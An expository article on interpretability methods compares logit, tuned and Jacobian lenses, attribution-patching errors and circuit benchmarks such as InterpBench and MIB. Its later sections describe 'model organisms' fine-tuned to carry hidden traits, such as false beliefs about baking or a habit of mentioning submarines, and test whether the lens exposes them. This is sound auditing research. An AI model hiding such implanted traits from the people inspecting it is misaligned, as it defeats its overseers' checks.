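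In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the model's average final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token about 16 times too little probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B were only 0.0068 bits apart, though one model is 75 times the size of the other. When a word rises or falls from layer to layer under the lens, the cause may therefore be a systematic bias shrinking rather than the model changing its prediction. The gap doesn't prove that the lens misreports the layer, since a middle layer need not behave like a rational forecaster.

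The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers, so after "gave" it would show "gave". On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. nostalgebraist, who invented the lens, had already tried to make it work on GPT-Neo by keeping the model's last layer in place, with only partial success. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, the model on which he first tried it, so the early results made the method look better than it is.

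### How the tuned lens is trained

The tuned lens follows from writing out what the logit lens leaves out. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the model's final logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}\left(h^{(l)} + \sum_{k>l} F_k\right)$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. But the later layers' contributions don't average out to zero, and the model may depend on that average as a kind of constant offset. Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced the zero with a learned vector $b_l$. They also found that the way activations vary drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end, so they added a learned matrix $A_l$ to translate from one layer's coordinates to the last layer's:

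$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

Gradient descent adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the model's weights stay fixed. Training starts from the identity (no change) and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million tokens in total. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the actual next word in the text, fitting the lens to facts that the model has not learned would not reduce this divergence.

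The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better on models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with at most 0.3 bits per byte more error than a lens trained for Vicuna. As a causal check, Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

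### What the first layers predict

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2026) used the tuned lens to study early predictions in four models. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the lens's top token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They conclude that models start from statistical guesses and refine them using context.

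Training the lens could produce much the same pattern. If the first layer held no information about the next word, the lens would minimize its loss by always giving the average of the model's outputs, and common tokens rank highest in that average. The constant $b_l$ alone can produce it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's interpretability team, reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. When the team removed the constant, the tuned lens's readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. Its whole advantage at those depths therefore came from adding the same vector to every input. The team didn't run this test on Pythia, and Gupta and colleagues interpret their own ablations as confirming that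 the readings reflect information in the early layers. Still, it would be worth seeing the Pythia readings with the constant removed before attributing the guesses to the model.

The evidence for the tuned lens is better in later layers. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and the lens showed the four valid letters rising to the top ranks before the model settled on one. To check this timing without a lens, they patched in the activation from the answer position of a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative". When they patched an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but when they patched a late enough layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer where the lens showed the four letters filling the top ranks.

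### How a trained lens gets ahead of the model

Training a lens to match the final output can make it show an answer that the model hasn't computed yet, and probes have the same weakness. In the earlier three-number example, the residual stream at layer 6 is (1, 1, 4), and a later MLP breaks the tie in favour of "Mary" because the third number is large. A tuned lens can reduce its training loss by learning to add three quarters of the third number to the first, which gives (4, 1, 4) and a confident "Mary". This matches the final output only because the lens performs the later MLP's computation. Using a number that no later layer uses would also lower the loss, as long as that number tends to be large when the answer is "Mary".

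When the model needs several steps to reach an answer, a lens like this can skip the steps in between. Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, partly to avoid this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in this case how much each number in the final residual stream moves when one nudges each number at layer $l$. The slopes differ from prompt to prompt because the network is nonlinear, so they averaged them over 1,000 text samples and over the current and all later positions. The average, $J_l$, stands in for all the layers after $l$:

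$$\text{J-lens}_l(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(J_l h)\right)$$

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_l$ is the identity. Unlike the tuned lens, it isn't fitted to the model's predictions. Its top words are the words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

The lenses were compared on six sets of prompts for which the model should compute a known intermediate word that is not in the prompt and is not the answer. On one prompt, the model had to get to "Mars" before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through, and ranked the other steps lower, if they appeared at all.

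The J-lens recovered the most intermediate words on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on two sets, where the next token at the chosen position was only a period or a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens associates with a word. On multi-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one word's direction for another's also changed the answer more often with the J-lens.

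Ranking the lenses by agreement with the final output reverses the order. The tuned lens does best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens does worst, behind even the plain logit lens through most of the network. Choosing a lens only by how well it predicts the output would therefore favor the tuned lens, which is the least useful for seeing intermediate steps.

The developers of the J-lens ran this comparison, and some of the tests favor it. A word counts as recovered if it ranks high enough at any layer, so misleading words at other layers don't lower the score. Another test erases a direction and measures the change in output, which is close to how they define the J-lens. They describe the ordinary logit lens as very useful in practice and say it captures much of the same content, though less reliably in earlier layers.

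The J-lens mostly finds concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. In Sonnet 4.5, it is most informative at about 38–92% of the depth, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why an averaged Jacobian can come close to the best possible linear readout. The match gets worse as the later layers become less linear and as the activations depart from a normal distribution.

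### When a vector steers the model but the lens shows nothing

Researchers can also look for information that the lens misses by testing what an intervention can make the model do. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors by subtracting average activations on plain prompts from average activations on prompts with worked examples. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. He tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each of the 72 task-model pairs, he compared the accuracy of steering with how often the logit lens had the right token in its top ten, at whichever layer it did best.

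Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed. He found three, but the opposite was more common. With a cutoff of 10% for both methods, steering worked and the lens didn't in 14 pairs, and 13 of these remained when he switched to a tuned lens. On the base Llama model, for example, steering produced the right capital 88.0% of the time, while the lens had the right token in its top ten only 5.6% of the time.

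His tuned lens is much weaker than the original. It is diagonal, so it can rescale each coordinate and add a constant but can't move information from one coordinate to another. In the three-number example, it could never use the third number to raise the score for "Mary". He also trained it to reproduce the final layer's activations rather than the final prediction. A simple problem of scale or offset can't explain the 13 surviving cases, but we don't know what the full tuned lens would have shown.

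The count of 14 is also uncertain, because the paper's main table lists only 10 such pairs. The longer list has one extra pair for each of four models. The extra pair for the instruction-tuned Gemma uses a task that reverses a sentence's sentiment, and Nadaf calls the lens's usual first-token score uninformative for that task.

For the 10 pairs, he also trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the activations. He tested it on inputs it hadn't seen and compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers, to rule out lucky guessing. It could predict the answer for 5 of the 10, including the capitals example, where the right token was in its top ten about 40% of the time. In these 5, the activations contained information about the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode. The clearest example was naming a word's first letter with the instruction-tuned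 Gemma, where accuracy was 0.081 with the lens and 0.912 with the network.

Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder he tried. Three of them involve naming an object's color. Because there are so few common colors, the network trained on shuffled answers already scored between 0.88 and 0.99. That left almost no room for the network trained on the real answers to do better, so these three cases are weak evidence either way.

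A more basic problem with using steering as the reference is that successful steering shows that the model can be made to produce the answer. The model may work the answer out only after someone adds the vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the lens's best score on capitals, 0.056, came at layer 32. The lens at the last layer is the model's own output, so the unsteered model rarely had the scored token among its ten likeliest next tokens. The lens's low scores are therefore weak evidence against it, since the model usually wasn't about to give the answer.

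Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs, where its best score on capitals was still only 0.078. This is odd if the readings include the last layer, because a model about to name the capital must rank it near the top there. The scoring may explain part of the gap. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens had to show one particular first token. But on the color task, steering the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens's score from 0.012 to 0.918, so the lens can detect at least some steered answers.

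### Attribution patching and its error

Attribution patching has a much cleaner reference. Let $M(a)$ be the model's output score, for instance the log-probability of the right word, as a function of one component's activation $a$ with everything else held fixed. An exact patch changes the activation by $\delta$, and its effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

If $M$ were a straight line, this would equal the slope times the size of the change. Attribution patching assumes that it is:

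$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass, the operation developers use in training, gives the slope for every component at once. On GPT-2 small, testing every attention head this way takes one forward run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, instead of a patched run for each of the 144 heads.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyzed the error with a Taylor expansion:

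$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope itself changes. The middle term is the part of the error due to this curvature. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L_3$ limits how fast the curvature changes along the patch. For small patches the middle term dominates. Zhang and Wang compare it with the estimate to get a reliability score:

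$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score near 0 means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

For example, let $M(a) = a^2$, and suppose a patch changes $a$ by −2, from 1 to −1. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × (−2) = −4. The true effect is 0, because $M$ is 1 at both points. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = +4, which brings the estimate to 0. The reliability score is 8/8 = 1, a clear warning that the uncorrected estimate is unreliable.

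The error can also make an important component look unimportant. If $a$ starts at 0 and the patch adds 2, the slope and the estimate are both 0, but the true effect is 4. Computing the reliability score would then mean dividing by zero, and Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature can't be worked out from the patched component alone, such as from the shape of a neuron's activation function, because a patch also passes through all the later attention heads and MLPs, which respond nonlinearly. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, much worse than no correction.

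### How large the errors are in language models

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 model-task combinations, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows eight of the 14 combinations. "One step" adds the curvature term once, while "five steps" splits the patch into five parts and corrects each separately.

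| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
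| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The uncorrected estimates are decent on IOI, the task most people use to try out these methods, and the five-step correction usually makes them good. The errors are large on factual completion, and the correction hardly helps there. The single-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M IOI, where the patches are so large that the remainder term dominates.

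In Zhang and Wang's comparison of the 14 combinations, one step reduced the error on attention heads in 13, by about 4% to 92%. Only one reduction was 72% or more, so the comparison doesn't support the 72–90% reduction they report as a general figure.

The factual results are also strange because integrated gradients, an older method, still had an error of 64% after ten steps on factual completion with Pythia-410M. The method averages the slope along the whole path from $a$ to $a + \delta$. In the $a^2$ example the slope goes from 2 to −2, so the average is 0 and the estimate is exactly right. With enough steps, the method must reach the true effect on any smooth function. The large error suggests that either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the exact patch weren't measuring quite the same thing.

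Two of Zhang and Wang's choices may also make attribution patching look worse than it would in careful use. For the factual and Greater-Than tasks, they corrupted the prompt by replacing its third token with a random one, which can change the activations more than a matched prompt would. They also measured log-probability instead of the logit difference, which adds curvature through the softmax.

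For choosing which heads belong in a circuit, the ranking often matters more than the exact values. Attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads on IOI in GPT-2. It missed head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names. Exact patching ranked this head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the five-step correction raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

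The reliability score catches most large errors but also raises many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, with a threshold of 0.3. It flagged 40% of them and caught 89% of those off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. These figures imply that about one estimate in six was off by more than half. The score did much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches.

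### What a correction costs

A Hessian-vector product gives the curvature term without computing the full matrix $H$, by differentiating the slope once more in the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. They ran the one-step correction on models of 8 billion parameters and more in 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, whereas integrated gradients with ten steps would have needed about 25 GPU-days. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

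Those figures don't include a comparison with exact patching. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and per prompt for a one-step correction. An exact patch of one head needs only one forward run, which takes less compute than a backward pass. Unless the correction can share computation across heads, patching the flagged heads exactly would take less compute and be more accurate.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and shift the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. On the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by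 17–26% compared with using the same total computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

A component's errors also recur across prompts, so its past errors can help correct the estimate of its average effect on new ones. On factual completion, where the curvature correction did little, this cut the error in the estimated averages by 75–79%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the curvature correction, because they cover averages over many prompts, while the earlier ones cover the five strongest components. The earlier paper's two authors also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent check of their claims about the error.

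Several other groups have proposed corrections. AtP*, from 2024, targets specific known failures of attribution patching, relevance patching replaces the gradients with other propagation rules, and GIM adjusts how gradients flow through softmax and normalization. In the tests by Zhang and Wang, GIM was less accurate than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations, though they point out that it was designed to improve the faithfulness of whole circuits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because components can interact when researchers patch them together.

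## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

An exact patch is a good reference for attribution patching, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either one finds the mechanism. To test that, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know, so they can count how many of its parts a method finds and how many false ones it adds. Language models are seldom suitable because nobody designed their circuits, and researchers found the published circuits with the same kinds of methods that need testing.

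Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe a circular problem in *InterpBench*. Before we trust a procedure for checking circuits, we should confirm that it can tell true circuits from false ones, but to do that we need circuits already known to be true. They solve this by building networks around a circuit chosen in advance.

### Planting a mechanism

The most direct way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write its weights instead of training them. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Because the weights are derived from the program, researchers know what each component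 does.

However, compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, which means they don't represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Tracr's developers also accept that people will probably never compile a full language model with it.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to follow a given program. They assigned each part of the program to a component of the network, such as a particular attention head. During training, they replaced the value of one part of the program with its value from another input, and made the same swap in the matching component of the network. The training loss penalized any difference between the two resulting outputs, so if the swap changed the program's output from 3 to 5, the network was trained to make the same change.

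The procedure so far is an existing method called interchange intervention training. It never intervenes on components without an assigned role, which can end up doing part of the computation. In networks trained this way, patching some components outside the intended circuit did have large effects. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for wrong outputs when they swap the activation of an unassigned component. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit.

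### Which methods find the planted circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 networks. The best known is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which patches a model's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which components can be switched off (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison by ACDC's developers was much less clear. Edge attribution patching (EAP), attribution patching applied to connections, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was highly competitive with ACDC. This fits the evidence that a single slope can be a bad estimate of a large patch's effect.

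In another test with a planted circuit, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to follow a known IOI circuit. Each method ranked all the connections, and they scored the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should average 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.81 in one version and 0.71 in another, and plain EAP scored 0.73. Surprisingly, exact patching of each connection, which EAP approximates, scored 0.28.

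Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons why exact patching doesn't always score highest. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection alone, so it can misjudge connections that matter in combination. But noise from a small sample should push the score toward 0.5. A score of 0.28 suggests that the ranking is informative but reversed, since flipping it would give 0.72. Perhaps many of the circuit's connections lower the logit difference, which puts them at the bottom of a list that starts with the largest positive effects. Ranking connections by the absolute size of their effects would test this.

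The order of the other methods may not mean much either. The random ranking's score of 0.44 gives some idea of how far chance can move a score on this one network.

### Scoring circuits without an answer key

The planted network is one of five models in MIB. The others are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and nobody knows their true circuits. The four tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object whose color the prompt states, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the last two because, unlike the first two, they had not been studied extensively.

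One of the benchmark's two tracks is for methods that find circuits. Without an answer key, it relies on faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it patched, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything patched. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model and −4 for the fully patched model. A circuit with an $m$ of 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit with an $m$ of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25, which is above 1 because its logit difference in favor of the right answer is larger than the full model's.

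Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upward, and the benchmark combines their scores in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the connections. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0 for circuits that behave exactly like the model, so a faithfulness of 1.25 improves CPR but worsens CMD.

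| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | IOI, Qwen (CMD) | IOI, Llama (CMD) | ARC-Easy, Llama (CMD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
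| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average. Circuits made of whole components did badly, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing connections. With Llama on ARC, these circuits barely beat random ones. The information flow routes method compares the outputs of components with the inputs of later ones and makes no interventions. It did worse than random circuits in three of the 11 combinations of model and task, though Mueller and colleagues describe it as significantly better than random.

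A method's result on the planted circuit was a poor guide to its faithfulness elsewhere. Information flow routes tied with the overall leader there, while exact patching came last there but first for IOI on GPT-2. The planted network is the only one in the benchmark where anyone can check a ranking of connections against the known circuit, though a single network is weak evidence. The faithfulness scores also depend on patching with the same altered prompts that most of the methods use to find circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected methods that use those prompts to do better than methods that patch in averages, partly because using the prompts matches the evaluation more closely.

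CMD also gives very little weight to small circuits, the ones a person might hope to understand. The integral runs over the proportion of connections, so half of it covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections. If faithfulness is 0 up to that point and then climbs steadily to 1, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is what random circuits scored on GPT-2. Circuits with under 1% of the connections together add at most about 0.01 if faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. A method could therefore have an excellent CMD even if its smallest circuits have a faithfulness of 0.

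### Scoring single variables

MIB's other track tests methods that locate one variable of a hypothesized algorithm. For example, a model might add 17 and 75 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, while 11 + 71 requires no carry. If a method has found the carry variable, swapping its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 82 instead of 92. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

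DAS, which learns directions by gradient descent, did best. This is unsurprising because only DAS used the hypothesized algorithm to construct its features, while the other methods used it to select theirs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break an activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary, did no better than the activation's plain coordinates. In Gemma on the color questions, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable for the position of the right answer. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 77%, selected coordinates 63%, selected SAE features 51%, and swapping the whole vector 44%. Swapping the whole vector was enough for the answer letter, scoring 100% at the best layer.

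For the carry variable, DAS reached only 69% in Gemma and 65% in Llama, even at the best layer. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may not compute one, as Mueller and colleagues suggest. Testing the methods on a network deliberately built to compute a carry would have distinguished these explanations.

### Later leaderboard results

A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these baselines on private test data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the variable track, where non-linear methods gave significant gains. Scores on the circuit track were already so close to perfect that improvements in CMD were tiny. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its method did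 slightly better than EAP-IG for IOI on GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02 against 0.03), but much worse than plain EAP for the color questions on Llama (0.45 against 0.09).

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) averages several methods and claims the lowest CMD and highest CPR on both the public and private leaderboards. In the final results from Arad and colleagues, its combined method has the highest CPR on all three combinations it was entered for, but the lowest CMD on only one. None of the new circuit methods has a score on the planted circuit.

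A high CPR can also be a bad sign. For IOI on Gemma, EAP-IG's CPR was 3.20, so on average its circuits moved about three times as far from the fully patched model as the complete model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found the same problem in a newer method, MAttr, over 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had a higher CPR than the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. The reported totals imply an average CMD of about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random circuits in MIB scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so a method can lead on CPR with circuits that resemble the model less than random ones do. (The comparison is loose, because JuntaLearner and MAttr select whole components.)

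Other researchers now use MIB to check new tools. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it to compare relevance patching with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers can also test methods on a circuit they have already explained, which takes less work than planting one. MIB does this in part, since its IOI baselines in the variable track cover only attention heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified. But the published IOI circuit was itself found by patching, so a patching method that recovers it only shows agreement with earlier patching. That circuit also failed the hardest completeness test in its own paper.

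*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines the use of such explanations as an answer key. The researchers gave an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits, along with tools that included the logit lens and activation patching. The agent had to work out what each component does, and GPT-5 compared its answers with the published descriptions. The agent appeared competitive with human experts, but that impression did not hold up when the researchers examined where the two disagreed.

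Some published descriptions were doubtful. An earlier study of Pythia-160M had labelled head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time, yet an agent that declined to use the label would have lost marks.

The answers may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, with their functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5 showed signs of remembering the circuit too. To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of them. Accuracy hardly fell until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, then dropped sharply. So the agent did use the experimental results, but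 its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could have come from either memory or patterns still visible through the noise.

They then tried to judge the explanations without a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well a grouping puts interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2, the published grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The published grouping for a task about colored objects in GPT-2 medium scored only 0.02. The published groupings are clearly better than chance, but these scores give only modest support for treating them as correct.

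*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench networks as the answer key rather than human explanations of trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, who built InterpBench, had considered its networks unsuitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions.

### The logit lens on model organisms

Circuit benchmarks don't test the logit lens because it doesn't select components. Researchers have instead tried it on model organisms, which are language models they train to have a particular trait. They know the trait but not how the model implements it, so they test whether the lens reveals the trait to someone looking for it.

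Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 such models from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The traits were belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They instilled each trait in up to seven ways. They trained some models on example conversations or synthetic documents, both forms of supervised fine-tuning, and others on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO). In some versions they mixed in unrelated data. In the most realistic version, they built the trait into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used.

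A model that shows its trait more often would be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until model versions with the same trait showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points. They also excluded versions whose trait was easy to guess from ordinary outputs.

They scored the lens as follows:

1. Run the trained model and the model it came from on 10,000 chat exchanges, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
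2. Apply the logit lens to the difference, at the last 3 tokens of the prompt and the first 32 of the response.
3. Ask another AI model, which knows the trait, which of the top 100 tokens at each position relate to it.
4. Add up the probabilities of those tokens and average over positions.

A score of 0.2 means relevant tokens hold 20% of the lens's probability on average. To estimate how much of a score is noise, the researchers also used the judge for one trait to score models that had a different trait.

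The table gives the OLMo results for the submarine trait. The last column shows the highest score, across the three layers tested, from applying the lens to the trained model's activations without subtracting anything.

| How the trait was trained in | Difference, layer 14 | Difference, layer 15 | Trained model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO within the original training | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.0008 |
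| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.0005 |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 0.101 | 0.208 | 0.0005 |
| Example conversations, mixed data | 0.008 | 0.162 | 0.0002 |
| Example conversations, unmixed | 0.003 | 0.687 | 0.0002 |

At layer 15, the last layer, the scores differed by a factor of 20 between models that mentioned submarines about equally often. The model that scored highest there scored lowest at layer 14. The cake and Italian food traits did not score above 0.024 at any layer. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order made little difference, so the training method probably accounts for most of the spread, although Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training only for that family. The trait was generally harder to find in new models trained on the outputs of the first ones.

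The near-zero scores in the last column are partly due to the test's design. Most of the chat exchanges have nothing to do with submarines, so a lens that correctly showed the next-token prediction would rarely show naval words. The results are evidence against using the lens to discover a hidden trait when no earlier version of the model is available, but they provide little evidence about whether the lens shows current predictions correctly.

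### Whether damage from training explains the differences

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suspected that some training methods damage the model and that the damage affects the test. They reran the lens on 19 of the OLMo models with a different AI judge and got results qualitatively consistent with the original ones. They also measured the models' chat quality, how natural their written reasoning looked, and their general knowledge, using the MMLU exam for the last.

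With the trained model alone, the lens found the trait more easily in models that had kept more of their abilities. The rank correlation between lens scores and MMLU scores was +0.76. The researchers attribute most of this to the training method, since models trained with DPO usually scored higher on both measures than models trained by imitation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that preserving a model's abilities makes its trait easier to find.

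The lens scores behind the correlation are also tiny, ranging from 0.00016 to 0.00087 in the submarine family. The listed tokens came from layer 7, where Szablewski and colleagues had found no score above the noise level. The tokens counted as relevant included "rail", "defenders" and "/sub". When the lens used the difference between models, which gave the strongest signals, the correlation with MMLU was only +0.16, so damage to general abilities doesn't seem to explain the 20-fold spread.

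Wang, Bau and Wallace found better evidence in another set of models, called Pando, that use a hidden rule to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. An AI agent tries to infer the rule from ten decisions and the lens's output. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with DPO without changing their rules. The lens's usefulness to the agent increased most in the models whose MMLU and chat scores improved most. Changes in four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation beyond what the depth of the rule explained. In one model whose rule depended heavily on the brand, the agent's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76 as "BMW" moved to the top of the lens's list in most cases where that brand led to a "no".

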